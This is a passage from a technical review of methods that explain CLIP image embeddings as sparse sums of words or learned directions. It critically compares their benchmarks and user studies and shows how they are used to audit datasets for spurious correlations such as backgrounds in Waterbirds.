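EXPLAIN-R, which Hoang-Xuan and colleagues presented in 2025, takes its words from captions instead of CLIP's similarities. As Peirone and colleagues describe it, a separate captioning model writes several captions for each image (ten in their ImageNet experiments), and the method scores each concept by its share in these captions. A trained network then turns the scores into a substitute for the image embedding, called a surrogate.

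The surrogate only has to have the same similarities to texts as the original embedding, and need not resemble it otherwise. For each image in a batch, a softmax over its cosine similarities with all the captions gives a probability for each caption, and training brings the surrogate's probabilities close to CLIP's. Training also does this for each caption, with a softmax over its similarities with all the images.

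Peirone and colleagues trained EXPLAIN-R on ImageNet to compare it with GRACE. They also tested a version without captions, which marks the words with the highest CLIP similarity as present and all others as absent.

| Measure | CLIP | EXPLAIN-R, captions | EXPLAIN-R, CLIP similarities | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.9% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, agreement | | 50.2% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
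| Flowers102, accuracy | 63.4% | 15.5% | 26.7% | 32.1% |
| Food101, accuracy | 80.9% | 45.9% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Flickr30k, image to text, recall at 1 | 67.2% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 48.5% |

Both versions of EXPLAIN-R are more accurate than GRACE on ImageNet, and the version without captions also agrees with CLIP more often, although Peirone and colleagues write that GRACE consistently beats EXPLAIN-R in classification. GRACE's advantage is on the datasets it had not trained on. EXPLAIN-R with captions also found the right Flickr30k image for a text more often than GRACE, with a recall at 1 of 49.3% compared with 42.8%.

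Captions make EXPLAIN-R's explanations harder to interpret. If the captioning model mentions a saddle, "saddle" gets a score whether or not CLIP's embedding encodes one. In the original results, EXPLAIN-R was trained on Flickr30k and reached a recall of 74.5% on it, compared with 67.2% for the CLIP model it imitates. The extra accuracy must come from the captioning model or from the training on that dataset. Such a surrogate may be useful for search, but its word scores don't describe only what CLIP has encoded.

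### Learning directions and naming them afterwards

GRACE and EXPLAIN-R start from a list of words. The alternative is to learn the dictionary from embeddings and look for names later.

**Sparse autoencoders.** *Discover-then-Name*, a 2024 method by Rao and colleagues, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP image embeddings and labels each learned direction with the closest word from a vocabulary. The words don't affect the directions or the weights. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the named features, so Rocchi and colleagues count it as a concept bottleneck model.

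This method names every direction, even one that responds to blurred pictures and has no good match. According to Rocchi and colleagues, small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or the random starting point can also produce very different dictionaries of directions that reconstruct the embeddings equally well. SpLiCE avoids this problem because its word vectors are the same in every run.

Rocchi and colleagues propose a partial check, which tests whether a nonnegative weighted sum of a few of the autoencoder's directions can reproduce each direction that a supervised model has learned for a human-defined concept. Failure on concepts that ought to be present would be a reason to distrust the dictionary, though success doesn't show that the remaining directions mean anything.

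**Rotated principal components.** Zhao and colleagues start with a singular value decomposition of the image embeddings, $A \approx UDV^\top$, which finds the k perpendicular directions that capture the most. They then choose a rotation R and use

$$Z = UDR, \qquad Y = VR,$$

where Z contains the images' weights and Y the directions. The rotation cancels in the product, since $ZY^\top = UDRR^\top V^\top = UDV^\top$. It therefore leaves the reconstruction unchanged and affects only how easy the directions are to interpret.

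They choose R by the Varimax criterion, which favours weights that are either large or close to zero. Suppose two images have the weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to (1, 0) and (0, −1), so each image now uses one direction instead of two. The weights can be negative, as in this example. They add the words last, as labels for the finished directions.

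A rotation like this is meaningful only if the embeddings favour some directions over others. CLIP's loss gives no reason to expect its coordinates to mean anything, but the embeddings of real pictures could still cluster along particular lines. Zhao and colleagues tested this by rotating each embedding separately at random, which destroys any shared directions, and comparing the results with the originals. The ImageNet embeddings differed clearly from their rotated versions, but embeddings of pure noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on the two statistics).

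On ImageNet, the rotated components had a higher reconstruction cosine than SpLiCE at similar numbers of concepts. This is expected because the method fits its directions to the same image embeddings it reconstructs and has no sign restriction. Zhao and colleagues proved that a poorly matched vocabulary causes errors, but their proof probably doesn't apply to SpLiCE. It assumes that no weighted sum of the words, however many words it uses, can reproduce the true concept directions, whereas SpLiCE's error comes from allowing only a few words.

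**Directions shared by images and texts.** SCoCCA, the method of Gordon and colleagues, uses canonical correlation analysis. From pairs of an image and a text, it finds one direction for images and one for texts such that the scores along them correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next such pair among scores uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ for the covariance matrices of the centered image and text embeddings, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ for the covariance between them, a single decomposition gives all the pairs:

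$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2} = ASB^\top.$$

The dictionary for images is the first k columns of $\Sigma_X^{1/2}A$. The factors $\Sigma_X^{-1/2}$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$ rescale each modality so that it varies equally in every direction. This can correct differences in shape between the modalities that centering does not remove.

Gordon and colleagues name the directions by averaging the image embeddings of each ImageNet class and matching directions to classes one to one to maximize total similarity. They then use a Lasso that allows negative weights to find the weights for a new image.

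Sparsity is a likelier explanation than missing class names for SpLiCE's lower accuracy in the earlier comparison (48%, against 74% for SCoCCA). Gordon and colleagues' supplement describes SpLiCE's vocabulary as including the class names, so their absence is probably not the reason. SCoCCA's ten largest weights account for 30% of the total squared weight, compared with 89% for SpLiCE's, and SCoCCA was most accurate when about half of its 500 weights were nonzero.

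SCoCCA uses so many directions that its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original embeddings, compared with 0.58 for SpLiCE. On a smaller CLIP model the similarity was 1.00, but 500 directions can reproduce almost any vector in a 512-dimensional space. SCoCCA's accuracy is close to CLIP's because it reproduces the embeddings so closely, which makes it more like a change of coordinates than a short description of each image.

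**A cone for each label.** Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, learn several directions for each broad label, such as "animal". Different parts of the cone that these directions span can represent different animals. An image embedding becomes a sum with one component from the cone of each label that applies to the image:

$$z \approx B_1a_1 + B_2a_2 + \dots + B_Sa_S, \qquad a_j \ge 0,$$

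where $B_j$ contains the 5 to 20 directions for label j, and $a_j$ is zero if the label does not apply. Training alternates between fitting the weights and updating the directions.

Words only name the cones, and the directions inside each cone have no names. Human labels determine which cones can be used for each image. In a version without human labels, CLIP assigns each image the label names most similar to it.

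Li and colleagues tested the cones by searching for images that share one chosen concept with a query image. For SpLiCE, they assigned every vocabulary word to the most similar label and rebuilt the query from only the words for the chosen concept. The table gives the mean average precision among the top 20 results on MSCOCO. In the last column, a result counts only if it also matches the finer label, such as "dog" rather than "animal".

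| Query | Same broad label | Same finer label |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embedding | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| SpLiCE, all words | 0.737 | 0.627 |
| SpLiCE, words for the concept | 0.683 | 0.538 |
| Cone, labels from CLIP | 0.887 | 0.673 |
| Cone, human labels | 0.929 | 0.742 |

The cones do much better than SpLiCE, but they were trained on the broad labels that the first test uses. On the finer labels, which are a harder test, the cones with CLIP's labels are no better than the original embedding. Li and colleagues also trained an autoencoder version of their method with and without the restriction to nonnegative weights. Allowing negative weights lowered its score on the finer labels from 0.765 to 0.646. This supports using nonnegative weights even when the dictionary contains no words.

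### Training CLIP to be sparse

All of these methods interpret a finished CLIP model. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, instead trained a new model to produce sparse embeddings. They changed the usual training in two ways, adding a ReLU after the last layer, which turns negative coordinates into zeros, and using 72 times as many output coordinates (55,296).

CLIP's loss penalizes similarity between mismatched images and captions. If no coordinate is negative, the terms of a dot product cannot cancel, so the similarity is zero only when the two embeddings share no active coordinates. Images and captions about different things therefore tend to use different coordinates, which requires many coordinates. In small trials, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and adding coordinates helped only in combination with it. The ReLU also rules out most rotations of the embeddings, because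 they would make some coordinates negative, so individual coordinates may now be meaningful.

Qin and colleagues' main model uses about 0.66% of its coordinates at a time, or roughly 365. It was 77.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, but slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on average over six classification datasets. It ranked the right MSCOCO caption first for 59.9% of the images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse model mostly captures the main subject of a picture, whereas these captions often mention several subjects.

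Sparse CLIP compares its coordinates with the features of two existing sparse autoencoders. Two images that activate the same coordinate had an average cosine of 0.55 in ordinary CLIP's space, versus 0.52 for the autoencoder features and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The coordinates are therefore slightly more coherent. They are matched to words after training, by embedding a word and seeing which coordinates it activates. But 365 coordinates are far too many for a readable description, and Sparse CLIP cannot explain the CLIP models already in use.

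### A name for every part, or a better fit

SpLiCE guarantees a name for every part of its sum. The name may mislead, as "benefit" does for face powder, but a reader can always check it by embedding the word again. This guarantee is slightly weaker in GRACE, because its sum uses rotated word vectors and its gate can override a word's similarity to the image. With a learned dictionary, each direction's name is a separate claim, and a good reconstruction is not evidence that the name is right.

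It is easy to estimate how much imperfect names worsen the fit. Suppose a few perpendicular learned directions reproduce an image embedding with a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the word chosen as its name. If the mismatches are unrelated to one another and to the image, replacing every direction with its word lowers the cosine to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Because the reader sees the words, 0.45 is the figure to compare with SpLiCE's. Running the classification and retrieval tests with the words in place of the directions would show how much of a learned dictionary's better fit remains.

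## Whether the words describe the image

In ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" is the seventh most common word in SpLiCE's decompositions, although every picture in the class shows a real person. The word is wrong about the photographs, but it may be correct about CLIP, if CLIP's embeddings of people in kimonos lie near its embeddings of dolls. Whether the word is helpful therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know about the photographs or about CLIP.

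A test of a word list can check whether the named thing is in the image, whether CLIP's embedding encodes it, or whether the word helps a person. Most published tests check only one of these. Some would give the same score if someone shuffled all the words in the vocabulary.

### Dolls, signs and macro shots

At SpLiCE's usual penalties, a word rarely enters the list by chance. Its dot product with the part of the image embedding that the other words leave unexplained must exceed the penalty λ. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, this dot product has a standard deviation of at most 0.044, so λ = 0.25 is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that any of 15,000 random vectors exceeds λ is about 0.01% at λ = 0.25 and about 5% at λ = 0.2. Real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, so accidental matches are more likely than these estimates. Still, the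 embeddings of people in kimonos very probably do point partly towards CLIP's vector for "doll".

The vector for "doll" reflects every kind of caption in which the word appears. Bhalla and colleagues suspect a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. Many web pictures of dolls in kimonos would be enough for CLIP to associate the word with the garment, even if CLIP can distinguish dolls from people. Decomposing photographs of actual kimono dolls would test this. If "doll" gets a much higher weight in those photographs than in the kimono class, CLIP encodes the difference between dolls and people, and the word appears in the kimono class mostly because of its association with the clothing.

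Text inside a picture causes a similar problem. One of the six MSCOCO photographs that Bhalla and colleagues show contains a sign, and SpLiCE's list includes the text on it. They conclude that CLIP gives text priority over objects, which one photograph can't establish. There is broader evidence that text misleads such models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when misleading text appeared in the scene. The word "bicycle" can correctly describe the embedding of a picture that contains either a bicycle or a sign that says "bicycle", so a reader of the list can't tell which one is in the picture.

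The list for another photograph includes "macro shot", which describes the picture correctly without naming anything in it. Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP encodes geometric perspective. The photograph's subject could also explain the phrase, because photographers often take close-ups of insects and flowers, and CLIP may have learned to associate "macro shot" with them. Comparing the lists for close and distant photographs of the same insect would distinguish between the two explanations.

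### Presence or association

In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a word depends on the thing the word names being visible. They chose parts that usually go with a class, such as an animal's tail, and compared three groups of images: the class with the part visible, the same class with the part not visible, and another class that lacks the part. They used everyday objects from ImageNet, birds from CUB and buildings from MonumAI, a dataset of architectural styles.

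| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | How often pictures without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The first three columns of numbers are average similarity scores. Whether the part is visible changes the score by at most 0.17, while changing the class changes it by 1.4 to 4.4. The last column is exactly 50% for birds, which is what it would be if the scores contained no information about whether the part is visible. A high similarity with "beak" therefore mostly means that the picture shows a bird.

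This shows whether the thing is in the image, but not whether CLIP encodes it. The image embedding could encode a missing tail in directions that the text embeddings don't match, as it does with which colour belongs to which object. The result is also limited to raw similarities and small parts. SpLiCE might do better, because once "bird" is in the sum, "beak" enters only if it explains something that "bird" does not. But it might not, if what "bird" leaves unexplained is another association. Running the same three groups through SpLiCE would test this, and would be a stricter check than the distance from caption words.

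Peirone and colleagues tested more directly whether the things named are present in the image. They trained GRACE on TIPSv2 rather than CLIP, because TIPSv2's embeddings of individual image patches are aligned with text, unlike CLIP's. They then checked whether a word's weight was high in the parts of a scene that contained a given object. On ADE20k, a dataset with every object outlined, GRACE's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.482, where 1 would be perfect. ConceptScope, a method based on a sparse autoencoder, reached 0.399. For each class of object, the test uses whichever word located it best on the training images, so the result shows that some word's weight is high where the beds are, but that word may not be "bed".

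### What people preferred

Bhalla and colleagues also asked people to judge the lists. They took 20 random ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly and showed participants the six most important concepts from SpLiCE and from one of two other methods. Participants compared the explanations on scales from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction, and informativeness. The other methods were IP-OMP, an earlier matching-pursuit method, and LF-CBM, a "label-free" concept bottleneck model that learns its concept scores from CLIP similarities. The study followed the design of LF-CBM's own user study.

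Participants preferred SpLiCE to both alternatives on relevance to the image and on informativeness, and the differences were significant at a threshold of p = 0.01. SpLiCE also got higher ratings for relevance to the prediction, but the paper doesn't report that difference as significant. Its description of the study doesn't give the number of participants. This matters because twenty ratings from one person are not independent, and a t-test that treated them as independent would make the differences look more certain than they are.

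Participants could see the image, so their relevance ratings are some evidence of whether the named things are in it. The ratings don't measure what CLIP encodes, which nobody can see in a photograph. The informativeness ratings come closest to testing whether the words help, but a preference is weaker evidence than performance on a task. A stronger test would ask people to guess CLIP's prediction, or to spot its mistakes, with and without the list.

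Using only correctly classified images hides the difference between words that describe the picture and words that explain the prediction. When the model labels a photograph of a camel "camel", the two sets of words are largely the same. If it labels the camel "kangaroo", a good explanation of the mistake might contain "outback", which is irrelevant to the picture. People need explanations most when the model is wrong. The comparison also favours SpLiCE because its rivals explain a classifier's decision, and IP-OMP may list a concept because it is absent from the image. Such a concept can be relevant to the decision but look wrong beside the photograph.

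*Discover-then-Name* (Rao et al., 2024) includes a user study with more specific questions. For each direction the autoencoder had learned, participants saw the twelve images that activated it most and the word assigned to it. They judged whether the images had something in common and, separately, whether the word named it. The instructions give as examples "yellow", shown with images that share that colour, and "specified", shown with images that have no clear common concept. The same design would suit SpLiCE. If the twelve images with the highest weight for "kissing" showed heads close together, readers would know to interpret the word as describing that pose.

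### Why the lists are mostly nouns

Bhalla and colleagues sorted the words in SpLiCE's lists by part of speech and found that nouns dominate on every dataset they examined. Verbs and adjectives appear less often and with smaller weights. They conclude that both CLIP and the decompositions centre on objects, and suggest that a noun such as "lemon" already implies its attributes.

The Lasso penalty would produce this effect even if CLIP had no preference for objects. Suppose "yellow" and "fruit" are at right angles, "lemon" points exactly halfway between them, and the image embedding equals "lemon". The noun alone reproduces the image with a total weight of 1. The two attributes also reproduce it, but each needs a weight of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. SpLiCE picks "lemon" because the penalty increases with total weight. So if "yellow" is missing from a list, that isn't evidence that the picture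 has no yellow in it.

If this explanation is right, adjectives should appear when an attribute is unusual for its object, so the list for a green lemon should include "green" but the list for a yellow one should not include "yellow". The vocabulary, which comes from web captions, could also account for part of the result. If most of its entries are nouns, even a random selection would be mostly nouns. Comparing the share of nouns in the lists with their share in the vocabulary would test this.

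### Similar videos and similar weights

ConVisBench, the benchmark of 610 video pairs that people rated for similarity, allows a larger test. Peirone and colleagues decomposed the videos' embeddings from Perception-Encoder, a CLIP-type model, and measured the distance between the two videos' word weights in each pair. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. For comparison, it includes DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and Perception-Encoder without decomposition.

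| Aspect rated | Perception-Encoder, video to caption | DINOv2, video to video | SpLiCE weights | GRACE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main action | 51.1 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Main subjects | 57.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 60.9 |
| Main objects | 57.5 | 37.4 | 62.1 | 58.6 |
| Location | 44.4 | 57.4 | 43.7 | 56.3 |
| Order of actions | 47.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Average | 51.7 | 40.7 | 50.9 | 56.3 |

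SpLiCE's average is about the same as the undecomposed model's, and GRACE's is clearly higher. SpLiCE has the best score of the four for objects, which fits with its lists being mostly nouns. Its inconsistent choice among synonyms probably hurts its scores, because two videos count as different under this distance if one has "cup" and the other has "mug".

Peirone and colleagues conclude that GRACE's word weights isolate what matters and filter out noise, but the undecomposed model had a different task. Its score compares each video with the caption of the other, while the word weights compare the two videos directly. Captions often leave out where something happens. DINOv2, which uses no captions, is the best of the four on location and the weakest on every other aspect. More than half of GRACE's advantage over Perception-Encoder comes from location, so part of that advantage may come from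 comparing videos with videos. The right baseline would be the cosine between the two original video embeddings, but the paper does not report it for Perception-Encoder.

Peirone and colleagues also scored the reconstructed embeddings against captions, which allows a fair comparison. SpLiCE reached 44.7 and GRACE 41.5, both well below the original model's 51.7. Both decompositions therefore lose information that people use to judge similarity.

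The benchmark also doesn't test whether each word is the right name for its vector. If someone renamed "knife" to "trumpet" throughout the vocabulary without changing the vectors, every distance between weights would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A high score does mean that the weights preserve distinctions people care about.

### One word per activity

The disentanglement scores of the activity classifiers, 8.9 out of 100 for SpLiCE and 53.4 for GRACE without its consistency loss, have the same limit. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of word i's total importance that comes from the classifier for activity j. The disentanglement of word i is

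$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{25} P_{ij}\log_{25} P_{ij}.$$

It is 1 if the word matters for a single activity and 0 if it matters equally for all 25.

A list of words can score low even when it is accurate. "Knife" belongs in videos of cooking, gardening and carpentry, and "hand" belongs in nearly all of them, but a list that names these things correctly scores worse than one that uses a different word for each activity.

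A companion measure, completeness, is higher when each classifier relies on fewer words. It applies the same formula to the words each classifier uses, with the vocabulary size as the base of the logarithm. GRACE's 93.8 corresponds to a classifier that relies on one or two words, and SpLiCE's 18.3 to one that spreads importance across at least two hundred. The scale of the weights may exaggerate this difference, as it may the word counts. One word per activity is easy to read but loses some of what distinguishes the activities, and the classifiers predicted better from SpLiCE's weights (a mean average precision of 86.1, compared with 72.5 for GRACE's).

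### Does deleting a word show that SpLiCE is fragile?

Peirone and colleagues also deleted a word from the decomposition, usually the one with the highest weight, rescaled the other weights and measured the similarity of two videos again. In their examples, the similarity dropped sharply with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They interpret the drop as a sign that SpLiCE relies too much on a few words, since the videos had the same location and subjects.

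Arithmetic can explain the difference without any assumption of fragility. If the weights add up to 1 and the deleted word has weight p, deleting it removes p and rescaling adds p back across the other words, so the absolute changes sum to 2p. The distance to any other video can therefore change by at most 2p. For two identical videos described by equally weighted words, deleting a word from one description moves them apart by 25% of the maximum distance if there are four words, and by 2.5% if there are forty. SpLiCE puts most of its weight on a few words, so deleting one of them has a larger effect.

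The choice of distance may add to the effect. For the benchmark, Peirone and colleagues used the sum of absolute differences for SpLiCE and the Jensen-Shannon divergence for GRACE. In the four-word example, the divergence is only 14% of its maximum. If the deletion test used the same two measures, GRACE would look steadier than SpLiCE even if their weights were identical.

A large change after losing a word can also be appropriate. If "kitchen" was the only word for the location, removing it removes the information about where the video takes place. A code with thousands of small weights barely changes when it loses a word, right or wrong. A fairer test would remove the same share of the total weight from both methods' codes for all 610 pairs, rather than a few examples, and measure how much the correlation with human ratings falls.

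This deletion changes only the description, so it provides no evidence about CLIP. The deletion test by Gordon and colleagues is more informative because they rebuild the embedding without the concept and check whether a classifier's prediction changes. But this shows only that the deleted vector carried information about the class. Erasing the object from the photograph and checking whether its word disappears would test both whether the object was there and whether CLIP encoded it. Peirone and colleagues state that they do not establish a causal link between GRACE's words and the model's behaviour.

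### Errors that do not average out

Work on concept bottleneck models shows why good predictions are poor evidence that the words describe the image. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) set the weights of the layer that computes the concept scores to random numbers. With enough of these meaningless concepts, a trained classifier did almost as well on CIFAR-100 as one with real concepts, because many random projections together preserve the original embedding. The precision of 86.1 for SpLiCE's weights also comes from trained classifiers, so it isn't evidence that the words are right. Zero-shot accuracy is better evidence, since it involves no such training and random vectors did much worse than words.

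Schmalwasser and colleagues then examined concept labels that come from CLIP similarity. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes with known colours and textures, and trained LF-CBM with two kinds of imperfect label:

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained classifier | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
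| CLIP similarity | 56% | 99% | 54% |

The last column shows results using the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes instead of the trained classifier. With CLIP's labels, the trained classifier had compensated for wrong concepts, which hid the errors.

Random labeling errors do little harm because they average out. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, pictures with a concept have an average label of 0.75 and pictures without it have 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. Errors that depend on the content of the picture don't average out. If every picture of open water is labeled "boat", the average label for open water without boats is 1, and adding more of these pictures only reinforces the mistake.

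The 56% is not an estimate for photographs, because coloured shapes on a white background are very different from the images CLIP usually processes. Kazmierczak and colleagues' results suggest that the same kind of error occurs with real pictures, where a part gets a high score because its class is present. LF-CBM is also one of the two methods that SpLiCE outperformed in the user study, and that result is less impressive if LF-CBM's concepts were often wrong.

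SpLiCE doesn't train on such labels, but it uses the same text vectors and can inherit the same associations. Averaging the word weights over a dataset reduces errors specific to single photographs, such as a stray "kissing". It doesn't remove words that CLIP associates with the whole class, so "doll" remains among the top seven words for kimonos.

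## Auditing datasets and removing spurious correlations

Averaging word weights over many images describes a whole dataset. An auditor can use this description to look for spurious correlations, in which a feature appears with a class in the dataset but isn't part of what the class means. For example, Choi and Lim (2025) found in *ConceptScope* that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and only 15% are under water. A classifier trained on these pictures may learn to recognize the beach and miss swimming turtles. If the decomposition includes a word for the unwanted feature, the auditor can delete that word and check whether the classifier improves.

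### The audit, step by step

Bhalla and colleagues use SpLiCE for such audits, which take four steps:

1. Decompose every image with the same vocabulary, image mean and penalty.
2. Average the weight of each word over the images in each class.
3. Compare the averages between classes, or between parts of the dataset such as the training and test images.
4. For each suspicious word, look at the images in which it has a high weight.

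For a class y with $n_y$ images, the average for word i is

$$\bar w_i(y) = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{k=1}^{n_y} w_i^{(k)},$$

where $w^{(k)}$ contains the word weights of the k-th image. As with single images, it is safer to add up the weights of near-synonyms before comparing classes.

A word with an average weight of 0.02 across a class may have a weight of 0.2 in one picture out of ten and zero in the rest, or a weight of 0.02 in every picture. Plotting the distribution of the weights shows whether the word describes a subgroup or the whole class.

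SpLiCE can detect such biases without labels for the suspicious features, so nobody has to mark which pictures show swimwear. Bhalla and colleagues write that it doesn't need any labels, but comparing classes still requires class labels.

### Swimwear, deserts and purple flowers

In CIFAR100, which has 600 pictures in each class, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman", while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then plotted the weights of "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" for both classes, and found that these words were much more likely to appear for women. Including "trunks" makes the comparison fairer, because men's swimwear is often called trunks.

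They checked the result by hand and found at least 70 pictures, or 12% of the "woman" class, that show women in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed. They give no such count for the "man" class, so the word weights are the only evidence of a difference between the classes.

In the same dataset, "desert" has higher weights for camels than for kangaroos. This correlation accurately reflects where camels live, but it would mislead a classifier that had to recognize a camel in a zoo.

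"Lilac flowers" is a prominent phrase in the decompositions of ImageNet's monarch butterfly images. Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the class's validation images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the true share for such pictures could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 60%. They don't say how often other butterflies appear on purple flowers. If the share is similar, the flowers help a classifier tell butterflies from trucks but not monarchs from other butterflies.

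### Comparing splits and years

Waterbirds provides a better test because the correct answer is known. Its creators pasted birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, while in the validation and test images each class is split evenly between land and water. "Bamboo" is the highest-weighted word for the training landbirds, and its averages show the imbalance clearly:

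| Class | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The word is also accurate, since Choi and Lim list bamboo forest as one of the dataset's four types of background.

These averages give a rough estimate of the share of training birds in each class that are on land. Suppose "bamboo" gets weight only when the background is land. Half of the test landbirds are on land and the average for all of them is 0.010, so the average for a landbird on land is about 0.020. The training average of 0.0196 then implies that 98% of the training landbirds are on land. For waterbirds, the same calculation gives 0.0007/0.016, or 4%. Both estimates are close to the true values of 95% and 5%.

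To detect a shift between splits without choosing a word in advance, Bhalla and colleagues computed the distance between the average word weights of each pair of splits. For landbirds, the training average is 0.0182 from both the validation and test averages, which are 0.005 apart. For waterbirds, the training average is 0.0229 from the validation average and 0.0188 from the test average, which are 0.009 apart. If these are Euclidean distances, "bamboo" alone accounts for (0.0096/0.0182)², or 28%, of the squared distance between training and test landbirds.

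Two random samples from the same source would also differ a little, and smaller samples would differ more. This may be why the validation and test averages are further apart for waterbirds, the smaller class. To estimate the distance expected by chance, an auditor can shuffle the images between the two splits many times and recompute the distance each time.

Bhalla and colleagues also tracked changes over time in Stanford Cars, a dataset of cars from 1991 to 2012. For each year, they divided the weight of "convertible" and of "yellow" by the total weight of all words. The results closely matched the actual percentages of convertibles and yellow cars, including a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

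As Bhalla and colleagues note, these shares of weight have no meaningful unit. They can show that yellow cars became more common, but not that 5% of cars were yellow. One could convert them into percentages by labelling a sample of the pictures. "Yellow" is also an easier test than "grey" would be, because yellow is an unusual colour for a car and the word "car" doesn't already imply it.

### The photographs or CLIP's associations?

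Peirone and colleagues averaged GRACE's word weights over each ImageNet class and found several suspicious words. The top five for volcanoes include "chile" and "indonesia", and "casio g" is prominent for digital clocks, digital watches, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Another is "tokyo" for rickshaws, though that may only reflect a gap in the vocabulary. A high average can come from the photographs or from the way CLIP encodes them.

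Many of the volcano pictures may come from Chile and Indonesia, but CLIP could also associate volcanoes with these countries because captions often mention them together, even when the picture was taken in Italy. "Casio g" probably stands for a digital display, as Peirone and colleagues also suggest. They don't report checking the images.

When a word names a visible feature, an auditor can settle whether the feature is present by looking at the images. Doing so confirmed the bikinis and the purple flowers, and showed that the word "doll" for kimonos did not come from dolls in the photographs. This works less well for a country, which an auditor can seldom identify from a picture of a crater. Location data would help if the photographs still have any.

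Pictures that show the same object on different backgrounds can measure CLIP's own associations. Choi and Lim cut 100 albatrosses out of the Waterbirds images and pasted each onto an ocean and onto a forest. The average similarity with the word "albatross" was 0.281 on the ocean and 0.252 on the forest. The birds were the same, so the difference comes from CLIP's response to the background. The same method would work for testing word lists. If "lilac flowers" keeps a positive weight when monarchs appear on a plain background, part of its weight on ImageNet's monarch images comes from an association inside CLIP.

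*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for such associations in a larger set of real images. Given a query, it compares how common each feature is among the model's top-ranked images with how common it is in the whole dataset. For the concept "person" in the dataset EmoSet, the most overrepresented features include "smiling", "young girl" and "white shirt". The baseline matters because the top results could contain many smiles simply because most people in the dataset are smiling. However, the method relies on automatic labels of what each image shows, so labeling errors could also look like associations.

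### False alarms and missed features

Nobody has measured how often a suspicious word in a SpLiCE audit turns out to be wrong. Most of the published cases are words that proved correct, and the researchers haven't reported how many others they checked and found to be wrong. Someone could estimate the rate by choosing classes at random, inspecting the images behind each of their top ten words, and counting how many words describe something actually in them.

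An audit compares so many words that chance alone will produce some false alarms. If two classes did not differ, testing 15,000 words at a significance level of 1% could flag up to 150, though fewer in practice because many words would never appear. Shuffling the class labels and repeating the comparison would show how many false alarms to expect.

*S$^2$COPE* (2026) reports error rates for another method, in which a trained model writes phrases describing the images. The test used 29,967 photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, where coloured calibration patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" without being told about the patches. These phrases flagged 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the flagged images contained a patch.

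The researchers used labels for the patches to choose which groups of phrases to filter on, so the figures measure how well the phrases find a known artifact, not how often an auditor without those labels would pursue a harmless phrase.

An audit can also miss objects that are in the images. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) applied SpLiCE to two pictures that differ in whether a dog is in the centre or at the edge. "Dog" was among the highest-weighted words only when the dog was in the centre. The paper concludes that CLIP emphasizes large objects near the centre. It shows further examples but doesn't measure how often this happens. Objects that cause spurious correlations are often small and off to one side, like the patches beside the lesions, so their absence from the word averages is weak evidence that they are absent from the images. Objects can also be missing from the averages because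 the vocabulary has no word for them.

Averaging also makes rare features hard to see. If a word has a weight of 0.2 in 1% of the images and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.002, about a tenth of the average for "bamboo" among the training landbirds. Looking at the images with the highest weight for each word, including words with low averages, would catch some of these rare features.

### Does the classifier use the feature?

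A classifier may or may not exploit a correlation in the data. The most direct test is to change the correlated feature and see whether the prediction changes. *S$^2$COPE* added a coloured patch to pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognized correctly. The classifier then misclassified 74.9% of them, so it was clearly relying on the patches.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) instead uses gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to small changes. It applies them to a concept decomposition to find the concepts behind a biased decision, without labels for the bias. In a test on handwritten digits, each digit usually had its own colour. For every digit except nine, the correct colour was among the five most common labels for the concepts the method found. For nine, which was usually grey, the method found no biased concept in any of ten experiments.

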